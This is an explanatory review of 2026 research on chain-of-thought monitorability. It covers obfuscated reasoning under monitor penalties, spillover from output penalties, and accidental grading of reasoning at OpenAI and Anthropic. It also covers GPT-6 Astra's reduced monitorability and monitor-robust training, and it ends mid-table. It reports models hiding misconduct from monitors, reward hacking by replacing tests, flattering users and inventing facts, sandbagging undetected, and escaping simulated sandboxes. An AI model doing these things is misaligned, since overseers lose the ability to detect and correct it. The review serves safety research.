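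The same paper tested linear probes on the models' internal activations at the points where the models were writing their reasoning. The probes kept catching a high share of the cheating after the text monitor had stopped working, so the activations still contained information about the cheating that the text no longer showed.

However, the probes had an advantage because only the text monitor had been part of the reward, so training had put no pressure on the models to become harder for a probe to read. The outside monitor that Jiang and colleagues tried on their coding model had the same advantage. These results support keeping a second monitor out of training, but they don't show that a probe would be more reliable than a text monitor if the probe were used in the reward instead.

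Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, show that a developer can conclude little from a monitor's score when that score is part of the reward. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on basic programming problems with one visible test and a few hidden ones. A solution that passed the visible test but failed a hidden one counted as a cheat. Two of their monitors estimated how early in its reasoning the model had settled on its final answer, because the usual cheat in this environment was available from the start. Before training, both told cheating from honest work moderately well, scoring about 0.73 and 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

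The researchers ran each monitor three times, changing only the random seed. All six runs ended with a median monitor score of zero. Cheats made up between 9% and 16% of the model's attempts in three of the runs and between 88% and 94% in the other three, not far below the 98% in a run with no monitor. A developer who saw only the monitor's score would have seen what looked like complete success every time, and could not have told the good runs from the bad ones.

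A third monitor, a probe, failed because the training code read it at a different position in the text from the one Zhou and Tao had checked. It detected almost nothing there, so the model had no need to adapt to it. The probe's score was practically zero from the first recorded step, and cheats made up at least 95% of attempts in every run. In both cases, running the hidden tests exposed the problem immediately.

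These runs were small, and Zhou and Tao chose the setting partly because cheating is common there, so the proportions don't apply to other models.

### Penalties on the answer alone

Drori, Marks and colleagues (2026), in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, found that training can remove signs of penalized behavior from a model's reasoning even when developers take the natural precaution of penalizing only its final output. They call this effect spillover and identify two ways it happens.

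The same parameters produce a model's reasoning and its answers. Training that makes the model less likely to mention something in its answers may therefore also make it less likely to mention the same thing in its reasoning.

Penalizing a model's answer can also affect its reasoning because the model writes the reasoning first and the answer follows from it. Reasoning that openly discusses a shortcut is more likely to lead to an answer that mentions it. Standard RL gives one score to the whole sequence, so a penalty on the answer also applies to the reasoning.

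Suppose a model earns 1 for a correct result and loses 1 if its answer mentions the shortcut. The answer mentions the shortcut 80% of the time when the reasoning does, and 10% of the time when the reasoning leaves it out. If the result is correct either way, the model earns 0.2 on average when its reasoning mentions the shortcut and 0.9 when it doesn't. Training will favour reasoning that leaves the shortcut out, even though no monitor reads that reasoning.

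Drori and colleagues designed a remedy for each route. "Mind and face", an idea they credit to the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses one model to write the reasoning and another to write the answer, so the two no longer share parameters. "Reward targeting" changes which score applies to the reasoning:

**Ordinary RL: score for the reasoning = task reward − penalty on the answer**

**Reward targeting: score for the reasoning = task reward**

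The answer still receives the full score, including the penalty. In the example, both kinds of reasoning would now earn 1, so training would favor neither. Each remedy leaves the other route open, so the team also tried them together.

The researchers tested spillover in three settings, using open models from the Qwen family and averaging ten runs for each result. In every setting, they penalized certain content only in the answer, then checked whether it had also disappeared from the reasoning.

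| Task | What the penalty discouraged in the answer | Result with both remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Submit an answer that the model could reliably find only by reading the checking script | Mentioning the script | Spillover disappeared and the reward stayed high |
| Factor the derivative of a polynomial | Writing the derivative out in full | Most of the written-out derivatives returned, at the same reward |
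| Answer questions whose random "correct" answer appeared only in a hint | Mentioning the hint | Mentions of the hint returned, but the reward fell to almost zero |

Without the remedies, spillover occurred in all three settings. The models kept reading the script and using the hint but mentioned this much less often in their reasoning. In the hint setting, either remedy alone preserved the mentions with a smaller loss of reward. So the remedies clearly helped in two of the three settings.

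The polynomial task is weaker evidence than the other two. A commenter pointed out that the penalized behaviour in this task is writing something down, so if it disappears from the text, the model has stopped doing it. The researchers agreed that this was not obfuscation. The result still shows that a penalty on the answer can change how a model reasons, which was part of their claim.

Developers routinely train chatbots to give answers that look safe, so spillover from outputs to reasoning could affect many models. Drori and colleagues ask developers not to assume that training with an output monitor leaves the reasoning intact. Their evidence comes from small models in purpose-built tasks, and they recommend testing for the effect in the largest models.

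### Tasks the model had not trained on

In 2026, Mitrani Hadida, Bhanji and colleagues found that obfuscated reasoning can spread beyond the tasks that produced it, which makes it harder to contain. They trained two small Qwen models on multiple-choice questions that came with leaked information, such as a grader's incorrect scores or a user's mistaken belief. The prompt told the model to ignore the leak, but the reward favoured the answer that followed it. A language model penalized any sign that the trained model had used the leak. In some runs the penalty applied to the reasoning, and in others only to a summary written for the user.

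In each run, the researchers trained on three of these four tasks and tested on the fourth. They also tested on medical questions in which the user held a false belief and agreeing with it could cause real harm. When the penalty applied to the reasoning, the models cheated at nearly the maximum rate on the training tasks, and they also cheated on the held-out task and the medical questions. The monitor flagged almost nothing on any of them. Penalizing only the summary produced the same pattern, even though no monitor had scored the reasoning.

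This weakens one possible defence, which is confining monitor penalties to a few narrow environments. But the result was uneven. The published curves are the clearest examples from four runs. Special tags marked off the leaked information in training, and when the team put the information in ordinary sentences instead, the obfuscation carried over clearly for only two of the four held-out tasks. The model could also cheat on every task without written reasoning, and other researchers have found that obfuscation is less frequent when a model needs the reasoning to do the harmful thing.

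### Rewards that conflict and rewards that don't

Other training runs have left reasoning readable. In its December 2025 evaluation, OpenAI tracked monitorability through two of its largest RL runs and found no material loss, with a rise in the early steps. In 2026, Kaufmann, Lindner, Zimmermann and Shah proposed an account intended to predict, before training, which runs will damage monitorability.

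One analysis divides the reward into a part that depends only on the final output and a part that depends only on the reasoning text. The output reward determines what the model has to work out, and the reasoning reward determines which words it should write while doing so. The analysis's test is whether some text could earn the reasoning reward and also truthfully describe the work that earns the output reward.

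If a coding model has learned to pass its tests by cheating, and training then penalizes it whenever a monitor finds reasoning about cheating, no truthful account of the cheat can avoid the penalty. The reward for passing the tests conflicts with the penalty, and the researchers predict that the model's reasoning will stop reflecting what it does. They explain the results of Baker and colleagues this way.

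If a reward for writing the reasoning entirely in capital letters replaces the penalty, the model can earn both rewards and remain readable, because it can describe its cheat in capitals as easily as in ordinary type. The researchers call these rewards orthogonal and predict no effect on monitorability.

Rewarding sound reasoning can help monitoring. If a grader takes off points for errors in each step of a derivation, the model has to write correct steps to score well, and those steps lead it to better answers. The researchers call such rewards "aligned" and expect them to preserve or improve monitorability. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, also found that pressure on reasoning can help. They rewarded reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, without using a monitor, and improved monitorability in three models that had lost some of it.

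Kaufmann and colleagues tested the classification in two environments. In one, a model inserted a backdoor (a deliberate hidden weakness) into code, and a monitor checked for reasoning about the backdoor. In the other, a model tracked a series of coin flips to work out the coin's final state, and the monitor checked for reasoning about the coin. They paired each task with several rewards on the reasoning, and used both ordinary RL and a version in which the model learns from scored attempts in its prompt, without parameter changes.

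Monitorability collapsed under the rewards that had been classified as in conflict and stayed high under the others. In the coin task, one of the conflicting rewards penalized length, which made the model compress its reasoning until a reader could no longer tell for certain what it was tracking. Nobody had asked the model to hide anything, but text short enough to earn the reward could not also record the work clearly.

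The team also noticed that models had much more trouble learning to satisfy conflicting rewards than the other kinds. They attribute this to language models' strong tendency to reason openly, which training has to overcome first.

There are two possible explanations for why earlier studies disagreed. Some used rewards that were never in conflict, so nothing pushed the reasoning away from the truth. Others used conflicting rewards but applied too little pressure to overcome the models' tendency to reason openly. The second explanation also fits Baker and colleagues' experiment, in which the same monitor and reward produced a better model early in training and one that looked deceptive later. The classification predicts the direction of the change but not how much training it takes.

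### Where the classification falls short

The division into two rewards assumes that a reward on the output doesn't affect the wording of the reasoning, but Drori and colleagues showed that it can. In their hint experiment, nobody rewarded or penalized the reasoning, so on a simple reading there was no conflict, yet mentions of the hint disappeared. The account can explain this if developers count an output penalty that affects the reasoning as a reward on the reasoning. The hint task then becomes a clear conflict, because the model has to use the hint to earn the task reward. To apply the classification, developers therefore need to consider every penalty on the output, including those they never meant to affect the reasoning.

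Yan and Hewitt (2026) describe a harder case in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. Their training used only a flawed reward for the output, with no monitor and no penalty on how anything looked. In one task, the model earned a reward for exceeding the word limit set in the prompt. In another, it compared two answers that people had rated equally good and earned a reward for favouring the one from Google's Gemini. In a third, it earned a reward for code that passed some of the tests but not all.

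Across three open models, training on the flawed reward produced the unwanted behaviour in 87% of outputs on average, compared with 5% for training on the correct reward. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the unwanted outputs. In most cases, the models reasoned about the task as the prompt had described it. A more capable monitor caught slightly more overall, but no more than the weaker one on the comparison task. Yan and Hewitt raised the average detection rate to 85% by working out a description of the reward from the training data and teaching the models to mention it.

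Kaufmann and colleagues limited their account mainly to cases where the important work happens in the chain of thought. Writing too many words or leaning towards one of two answers takes no planning, so these tasks arguably fall outside its scope. But they do contradict the broader rule that only conflicting rewards harm monitorability. When Baker and colleagues trained a model with a flawed reward and put no pressure on its reasoning, the cheating remained plainly visible, perhaps because the model had to decide which files to edit. When misconduct requires no such decisions, the reasoning may never have contained evidence for a monitor to find.

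The account also assumes that a model's reasoning is transparent before the training in question begins, which may become less true. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looked at two warning signs: how well models solve problems without writing any reasoning, and how well they can control what their reasoning contains. Models that start out better at predicting text can solve more problems without written reasoning, and both RL and training on text from other models can increase models' control over their reasoning. OpenAI expects its models to become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent, a more pessimistic view than it took in its evaluation a year earlier. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that make systems monitorable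 were weakening in its tests of unreleased models.

Developers also have to classify the rewards in advance, and the classification depends on what behavior the output reward reinforces. A penalty for reasoning about cheating doesn't conflict with the output reward if every test measures the right thing and cheating is impossible. But if the tests have a flaw, the same penalty can teach the model to exploit it without revealing this in its reasoning. Developers would use such a penalty because they suspect flaws they haven't found.

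Even in a known environment, it can be hard to tell whether the rewards conflict. A mild length penalty might leave room for a full record of the coin flips, while a severe one does not, and where the conflict begins depends on how concisely the model can write. The ICML paper also found obfuscated reasoning in basic programming problems, where there seems to be no conflict because an honest solution can satisfy both the tests and the monitor. The outcome probably depends on whether the model finds the honest solution often enough during training, which a developer can only guess beforehand.

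A classification on paper also covers only the rewards developers know about. OpenAI and Anthropic have both discovered after the fact that they had accidentally graded the reasoning of some released models.

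## Reasoning graded by accident at OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic and OpenAI both try not to grade a model's reasoning during training. In the spring of 2026, both disclosed that they had accidentally done so with models they had already released.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), a report on the risks of Claude Mythos Preview, describes a technical error that gave reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of RL episodes. These episodes came from computer use through a graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. The same error affected the training of two earlier models.

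OpenAI followed in May. It had built a system that automatically detects training on reasoning, and a scan of past runs showed that some graders had had access to the reasoning of the models they scored. Graders are language models that read a record of another model's work and give it a score that feeds into the reward. OpenAI sent a draft of its findings to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which then published *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

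Redwood had already criticised Anthropic in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, which also covers two earlier exposures. The known cases include these:

| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | The training exposed reasoning to oversight, apparently because Anthropic had not settled whether it wanted to avoid this |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | An earlier technical error exposed the reasoning in under 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training |
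| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview | The later error let reward code see the reasoning, in about 8% of episodes for Mythos Preview |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | The affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories (records of single attempts) |
| GPT-5.4 Instant | Graders had access to the reasoning, and OpenAI later reran the training to check the effect |

These shares count the episodes in which the reasoning could have changed the score, and it may have done so in far fewer. Code that only runs tests on the finished work gives the same result whether or not it receives the reasoning. But in some of Anthropic's episodes the reward code included preference models, which score how good a response seems, and a preference model could well lower a response's score because of what its reasoning contains.

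### What Anthropic knew about the effect

Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons. It thought the error might have made the model somewhat better at keeping secrets or at working without readable reasoning.

Some evidence for this comes from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model has to complete a side task without a monitor detecting it. Among attempts with long reasoning, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. But Mythos Preview was also much more capable than its predecessors, and the same error had affected Opus 4.6, so we can't tell from this comparison what caused the increase.

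In another test, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model did just as well. This is good evidence that the model wasn't hiding a code in its choice of words, at least in mathematics. The test doesn't show whether the model leaves things out of its reasoning.

Apart from the error, judgments of reasoning had also entered the training through data from earlier models. Anthropic had trained Mythos Preview on transcripts from those models, and had screened some of the transcripts with filters that could read the reasoning. The earlier models had themselves learned from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A habit of leaving things out could pass down this chain even if Anthropic never graded reasoning again.

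### Redwood's criticism of Anthropic

Redwood Research was less worried about Mythos Preview itself than about Anthropic repeating a mistake. It argued that after finding the small error in Opus 4.6, Anthropic should have changed its process so that the same kind of mistake couldn't happen again. Redwood guessed that many groups had been building training environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them.

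Redwood suggested reading exactly what the reward code received in 100 random episodes, which would have easily caught the larger error. If 8% of episodes exposed the reasoning, the sample would contain about eight of them, and the chance of drawing none is roughly 1 in 4,000. The same check would almost certainly have missed the earlier error, which affected 0.01% of episodes, because a sample of 100 would include an affected episode only about 1% of the time.

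For rare errors, Redwood proposed an automated test that changes only the reasoning in an episode and reruns the reward code. If the score moves by more than its usual random variation, the reasoning counts towards the reward. Redwood estimated that noticing the error in the 4.6 models should have taken someone a few hours, and that a fairly reliable process for catching faulty environments would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

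Redwood also conceded that Anthropic's risk report depends little on readable reasoning, so protecting that reasoning had not been a top priority, and that these incidents aren't typical of the company's safety work. Redwood worried that developers will soon rely on measurements like these to decide whether a model is safe, while handing more of development to AI systems that may miss such mistakes.

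Anthropic's tests show why it matters to keep monitors out of training. Anthropic had Mythos Preview rewrite records of reward hacking to make them less likely to be flagged by the company's training monitor. After one rewrite, every hack tested still showed up often enough to count as a severe issue. When the model had up to 50 attempts and could see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below that threshold. Anthropic considered the second test unrealistically harsh because it doesn't train against this monitor. The 8% error involved reward code, not this monitor, but it shows that a company can be wrong about what its training uses.

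Redwood's article also praised OpenAI for seemingly having kept its models' reasoning out of the reward. OpenAI's disclosure came afterwards.

### OpenAI's evidence that little had changed

OpenAI concluded that the accidental grading was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood Research describes several pieces of evidence for this.

OpenAI compared graders that could read the reasoning with graders that couldn't. The two kinds agreed with each other about as often as two graders without access whose instructions differed slightly. If the reasoning had strongly influenced the scores, the two kinds should have agreed less often.

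OpenAI also tracked its monitorability score, based on the tests in *Monitoring monitorability*, the paper behind the company's December 2025 evaluation. The score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. Rerunning the training for GPT-5.4 Instant did not change the score, but OpenAI did not rerun it for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

OpenAI also ran experiments in which it graded reasoning on purpose, to see how much grading it takes to change a model's reasoning. All but one of these experiments involved more affected samples than any of the released models, and the properties OpenAI was watching, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, did not change substantially.

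Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI. It said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying these models. A large effect on the graders would have shown up in the comparison, and general damage to the reasoning would probably have lowered the monitorability score.

### How a rare statement could still disappear

The remaining 20% concerns an effect that is small on average but is concentrated in one important kind of statement. Redwood's example is a model that mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the trajectories where the grader can read its reasoning. The grader marks those trajectories down and otherwise ignores the reasoning. The model learns not to mention the goals, while the rest of its reasoning stays the same.

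For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected share of all trajectories would be:

**1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%, or 15 in a million**

Suppose the run contained 100 million trajectories, an invented figure. The grader could read the reasoning in 1.5 million of them and marked down 1,500 because of the goals. Redwood thinks that two graders without access might disagree 3% of the time merely because of their wording, which would be 45,000 disagreements here. OpenAI's comparison could not have detected another 1,500. The monitorability score would not have changed either, unless its tests covered this kind of statement.

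A model might still learn a lot from 1,500 penalties that all discourage the same thing. At the same percentages, a run of 100,000 trajectories would produce only one or two such penalties. The comparison of graders measures the share of scores that change, but what the model learns depends on how many change, so a very large run can contain a lot of training pressure that no such comparison would detect.

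Redwood could not put a firm limit on the damage. OpenAI treats the scale of its RL as a commercial secret, so Redwood guessed that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process. It also assumed that the grader comparison could have missed an effect on up to 1% of the affected trajectories. Under these assumptions, the reasoning could have changed the score on up to 1.5 billion tokens. Redwood thinks this is plausibly more RL, on a more capable model, than in almost any published research on how quickly grading damages monitorability.

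The review gives the product in the power-seeking example as 1.5 in 10,000, which is ten times too high. That figure would be right for a 1% effect, but the example uses 0.1%, which makes the total about 150 million tokens. The argument still holds, but with a tenth of the training pressure.

OpenAI's deliberate grading experiments answer part of this objection, because they used more affected samples than the released models had. Redwood found the experiments compelling for the properties OpenAI measured. But training may change some properties of reasoning much faster than others, so Redwood wanted OpenAI to repeat the experiments with rare statements about misaligned goals. It also asked OpenAI to measure the effect more directly, by taking the average difference between the scores of graders with and without access to the reasoning and dividing it by the usual spread of rewards in training.

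Redwood estimated a roughly 3% chance that the grading had suppressed such statements. OpenAI staff may already have known that this didn't happen, since they or their monitors had probably read enough transcripts to notice such goals even if they appeared in only one trajectory in a thousand. They told Redwood that they thought the scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons.

Even if it did happen, the model's reasoning would probably still have revealed an attempt to do damage. But developers would have lost early evidence that something was wrong with the model's goals, and models later trained on its output might also have learned to leave such evidence out of their reasoning. Redwood added that OpenAI's post would not convince a reader who suspected the company of cherry-picking its evidence.

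### GPT-6 Astra

The later decline in monitorability was much easier to measure. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and reported in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When OpenAI told it to do badly on a test on purpose without being noticed, it succeeded. It could also sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

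Astra also had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary on the system card, quotes results from tests in which models had to follow instructions about the content of their reasoning. In reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. When Astra had to solve a secret mathematics problem alongside its main task, a monitor that read both its reasoning and its actions always detected this. OpenAI inferred that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that take little reasoning. The commentary objects that a model can use written reasoning for the innocent-looking parts of a harmful task, just as a conspirator might write train times in a notebook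 that the police will read.

OpenAI's deployed monitors read actions as well as reasoning, and Tomek Korbak, then a researcher at the company, said they still worked reliably. But even when monitors could read both, Astra's monitorability was "significantly lower" than Sol's at most output lengths, according to the system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

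The same document reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. A monitor that caught 90% of Sol's misconduct and 45% of Astra's would produce that result even if both models misbehaved equally often. Such a large drop in the detection rate seems unlikely, because monitors that read only actions reportedly did better on Astra than on Sol. Still, the flags alone can't show how much of the improvement is real.

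*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the weakening the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) described in December came faster than AISI had expected. Without writing out any working, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). The earlier models AISI tested had managed only six-minute problems. According to its system card, Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

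AISI also tested a monitor that reads only a model's actions. Models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos with its safeguards switched off. It refused to try in 64% of the episodes, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all episodes. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

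### Causes with and without a monitor

Korbak attributed Astra's lower monitorability to a jump in intelligence, not to pressure on its reasoning or changes in its architecture. If so, most of the decline did not come from learning around a monitor, because a model that can do more reasoning internally writes less of it down, whether or not anyone reads it.

OpenAI's November study links better text prediction to solving problems without written reasoning, which supports part of this explanation. Developers try to lower perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, for reasons unrelated to oversight. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of the link and asks all leading developers to publish their own figures.

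OpenAI's study also found that some changes in architecture have the same effect. A model that does more computation in each step has less need to write its reasoning down. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) discusses a report that Astra uses a technique of this kind, called recurrent depth. The technique reportedly plays only a small part in Astra, and OpenAI believes it has had minimal effect on monitorability.

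*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that greater capability explains much of the decline but not all of it, because Astra falls well off the earlier trend. The losses were also concentrated in tests where honest reasoning would count against the model, such as those involving destructive actions. This would be expected if training had taught Astra to avoid incriminating itself. But tasks that need little written reasoning would also show larger losses, and the commentary recognises that this contributes to the pattern.

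The possible causes differ in whether a check plays any part in them:

| Possible cause | Does it involve a check? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Better text prediction, or more computation per step | No | Both go with more work done without written reasoning |
| Accidental grading of reasoning | Yes | OpenAI measured no clear effect, and Anthropic doesn't know |
| Penalties on answers that spill over into reasoning | Yes, though the check never reads the reasoning | Experiments on small models found it |
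| Training on earlier models' text | Only if those models had learned around a check | OpenAI found that it can increase control over reasoning |
| RL in general | Unclear | OpenAI's findings changed during 2026 |
| Knowing about the monitor while working | Yes, without any further training | Astra shortened its reasoning disproportionately when it knew of a monitor and was misbehaving |

The evidence on RL is the hardest to interpret. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, described poor control as a reassuring limitation, and the research behind it found that RL reduced control further. By November, OpenAI was reporting that RL can increase control. Astra's control grew during training, although OpenAI says it put no direct pressure on the reasoning. RL might teach this control as a side effect of something harmless, or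 some part of the reward might unintentionally favour discreet reasoning.

Redwood expects accidental grading to matter less than spillover and training on earlier models' text. In its review, it warned activists and company staff against focusing on accidental grading, since preventing it might not be enough to keep reasoning readable. In its article on Anthropic, Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that Claude models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's models did, largely because of training pressure unrelated to the technical errors. He suggested that Claude doesn't separate its reasoning sharply from its answers, so training on the answers also affects the reasoning.

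The most direct way to separate these causes is to repeat a training run with one of them removed. Only the developers can do this, so outsiders depend on what the companies publish. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a paper presented at ICML, proposes four indicators: how natural the reasoning is, how faithfully it reflects the model's actual thinking, how much misconduct a monitor detects, and how much the monitor gains from reading the reasoning. The paper's audit found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind discloses all four.

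## Monitors built to withstand training

Researchers disagree about whether developers should keep every detection signal out of training, as OpenAI and Anthropic try to do with a model's reasoning. Some want to ban training on these signals, while others think training with a well-designed monitor could make a model behave better without teaching it to hide bad behavior.

### The dispute

In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that developers should train a model only on its final output, never on how it reached that output or on what their analysis tools find. Developers need those tools to notice misconduct, and training on the findings teaches the model to defeat them. Mowshowitz also objects to indirect pressure, including selection by developers, but admits that avoiding all of it is very hard.

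OpenAI's 2025 advice against strong pressure on the chain of thought was milder. In the company post *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) still call the monitorability of reasoning an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disagrees in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). All training optimises some proxy for good behaviour. Developers accept this for a model's outputs but not for its reasoning, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason to allow training on outputs but forbid it on internal activations. He thinks whether to allow it depends on facts that nobody has established yet.

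Nanda argues that a monitor could withstand training because training tends to take the easiest route to a higher score. If a model can do well at a task only by defeating the monitor, the monitor has to be very robust. If honest work also earns a high score, defeating the monitor only has to be harder to learn than honest work.

A commenter on the post objected that developers need to keep some way of checking the model that they haven't trained on. If they train on behaviour, they can still read the reasoning, and if they train on the reasoning, they can still examine the activations. If they then train on the activations and the warning signs disappear, the model may have learned to hide them there too. Nanda replied that there are many tools for reading activations, and one may keep working after another breaks. He also doubts that these tools are good enough yet to serve as the final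 check, and says there is no lie detector he trusts.

Mowshowitz quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who agrees that developers should probably leave the reasoning alone but warns that even under a ban, a sufficiently capable deceptive model could choose to keep its deception out of the text.

### Three ways to cheat

Wong and colleagues, a team that includes Nanda, tested which monitor designs hold up during training. They used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in three environments where it discovered reward hacking by itself:

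| Environment | Task | Reward hack |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Solve medium and hard programming problems | Replace the tests |
| Medical chat | Answer a patient's question | Agree with the patient's wrong suggestion |
| Biographies | Write a paragraph about a famous person | Invent facts to add detail |

Each experiment consisted of ten runs that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the order of the training data and other random choices. The model trained without writing any reasoning, so the monitors could use only its outputs and activations. One monitor was a probe that had learned to recognise deception from unrelated examples. The other was a judge that read the output, using Qwen3 235B, a much larger language model.

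In the coding environment, the team first tried simply penalizing the model whenever the monitor raised a flag. Most runs still ended in reward hacking. With the judge as the monitor, the trained model solved slightly more problems than before training, and with the probe it solved slightly fewer. A model trained without the loophole did far better.

The model got past the probe in two stages. It began with hacks that the probe had always been poor at recognising. Later, when hacking was already common, the model's activations shifted so that the same text received a lower score. Wong and colleagues call this shift representation drift and measure it by comparing the probe's scores on the trained and original models. Drift is the more worrying stage because it could also mislead other tools that read activations.

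The model also learned to evade the judge. Some features of its responses were associated with missed hacks, and several of these became more common during training. One appeared in 5% of hacks from unmonitored runs and 29% of hacks from runs with the judge. Mowshowitz's rule would have allowed this training because the judge read only the final output, but the training still made the judge less effective.

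### Monitors with random errors

Wong and colleagues built artificial monitors to separate accuracy from robustness. They flipped a random share of the correct labels, which gave monitors that were right 90%, 70% or 50% of the time. The 90% and 70% monitors suppressed hacks and preserved performance at least as well as real probes and judges of equal or higher accuracy. Like the even monitor in the earlier invented example, the artificial monitors had no blind spot for the model to exploit.

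But a monitor with random errors still has to be accurate enough. In the coding environment, the model earned 0.5 for code that compiled and another 3 for passing the tests. With a penalty of 3 and a monitor that is right 90% of the time, the expected rewards are:

**Hacking: 0.5 + 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8**

**Trying: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25**

The 0.35 is the share of problems the model could solve at about the time hacking usually began to rise sharply. If the monitor is 70% accurate, the same calculation gives an average reward of 1.4 for hacking and 0.65 for trying. Under this reward scheme, trying earns more than hacking only when the monitor's accuracy is above 1 minus half the share of problems solved. That threshold is 82.5% for a model that solves 35% of the problems. It was 90% at the start of training, when the model solved only 20%, so even the best of the artificial monitors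 only made the two rewards equal at that point.

This is one reason easier problems should help. Wong and colleagues compared training sets on which the model initially solved 20%, 38% and 49% of the problems. Without a monitor, every run on the hardest set ended in hacking, compared with 60% of runs on the easiest. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on the easiest set. Doubling the length of those runs to 800 steps changed little, so the easier problems seem to have prevented some hacking rather than just delayed it.

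The expected rewards can't explain the unmonitored runs, because a successful hack always earns the maximum reward when there is no penalty. Wong and colleagues suggest that frequent rewards for correct answers reinforce honest work and so limit the hacking.

### How much of the reward comes from the monitor

A heavier penalty makes hacking less profitable, but it also gives the model more reason to get past the monitor. Wong and colleagues describe this trade-off with a measure called monitor reward dominance:

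**monitor reward dominance = average size of the penalty ÷ rest of the reward**

They calculate dominance over the first 20 steps, before hacking emerges. Suppose that all the code compiles and 20% of it passes the tests, which gives an average reward of 1.1. A monitor that flags 10% of the outputs at a penalty of 3 subtracts 0.3 on average, so its dominance is about 0.27 (0.3 / 1.1). Nearly all of those early penalties are false alarms, since there is hardly any hacking yet. High dominance can therefore mean a heavy penalty, a monitor that flags outputs easily, or both.

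The team varied the weight of the penalty, the threshold for flagging a response, and the form of the intervention. The intervention was a penalty that rose with the monitor's score, a fixed penalty for every flagged response, or screening instead of a penalty.

Higher dominance went with less hacking, with a correlation of −0.65. For probes, it also went with more drift, with a correlation of −0.24, which is negative because the probe's scores fell further as dominance rose. Statistically, dominance accounts for about 42% of the variation in hacking but only about 6% of the variation in drift. So the benefit of a stronger signal is better established than its drawback, at least for this model.

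Penalties failed when they were too weak and when they were too strong. When penalties were light or rare, the model hacked anyway and incurred the occasional penalty without having to evade the monitor. When the penalty rose with the probe's score and had twice the usual weight, 40% of runs collapsed into producing only incorrect answers.

Screening with a probe prevented drift completely, probably because a dropped response has no effect on the model, while a penalized one pushes it away from whatever raised the score. But the hacks the probe missed stayed in the training data and earned their full reward, so hacking still emerged in some runs. Williams and colleagues had the same problem when they filtered chatbot conversations. Screening with the judge worked no better than a penalty.

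### Stronger judges and narrower probes

Wong and colleagues also compared four language models as judges. All four were about equally accurate on a fixed set of examples before training. During training, the more capable judges tended to lose less of their accuracy, and the models they monitored ended up better at the task. The model trained with GLM 5.1 as judge solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for the one trained with Qwen3 235B as judge. Letting the judge reason before its verdict helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

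The team also trained a more specialised probe on outputs from three runs that had ended in hacking, then repeated those runs with the same seeds and the new probe in place. Hacking did not break out, and the model's activations did not drift away from the probe. In seven runs with new seeds, the probe still suppressed hacking, but the activations drifted as much as they had with the ordinary probe. A developer who looked only at behaviour would have missed this damage to the monitor. Building such a probe also requires completing several training runs and then repeating them, which is probably too expensive for large models.

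### The other two environments

For medical chat and biographies, Wong and colleagues combined what they had learned. They made the monitors quicker to raise a flag and replaced some hard problems with easier ones. They also used a stronger judge, and screening instead of penalties for the probe. The table shows the change in the rate of hacking compared with no monitor:

| Environment | Monitor | Simple penalty | Improved design |
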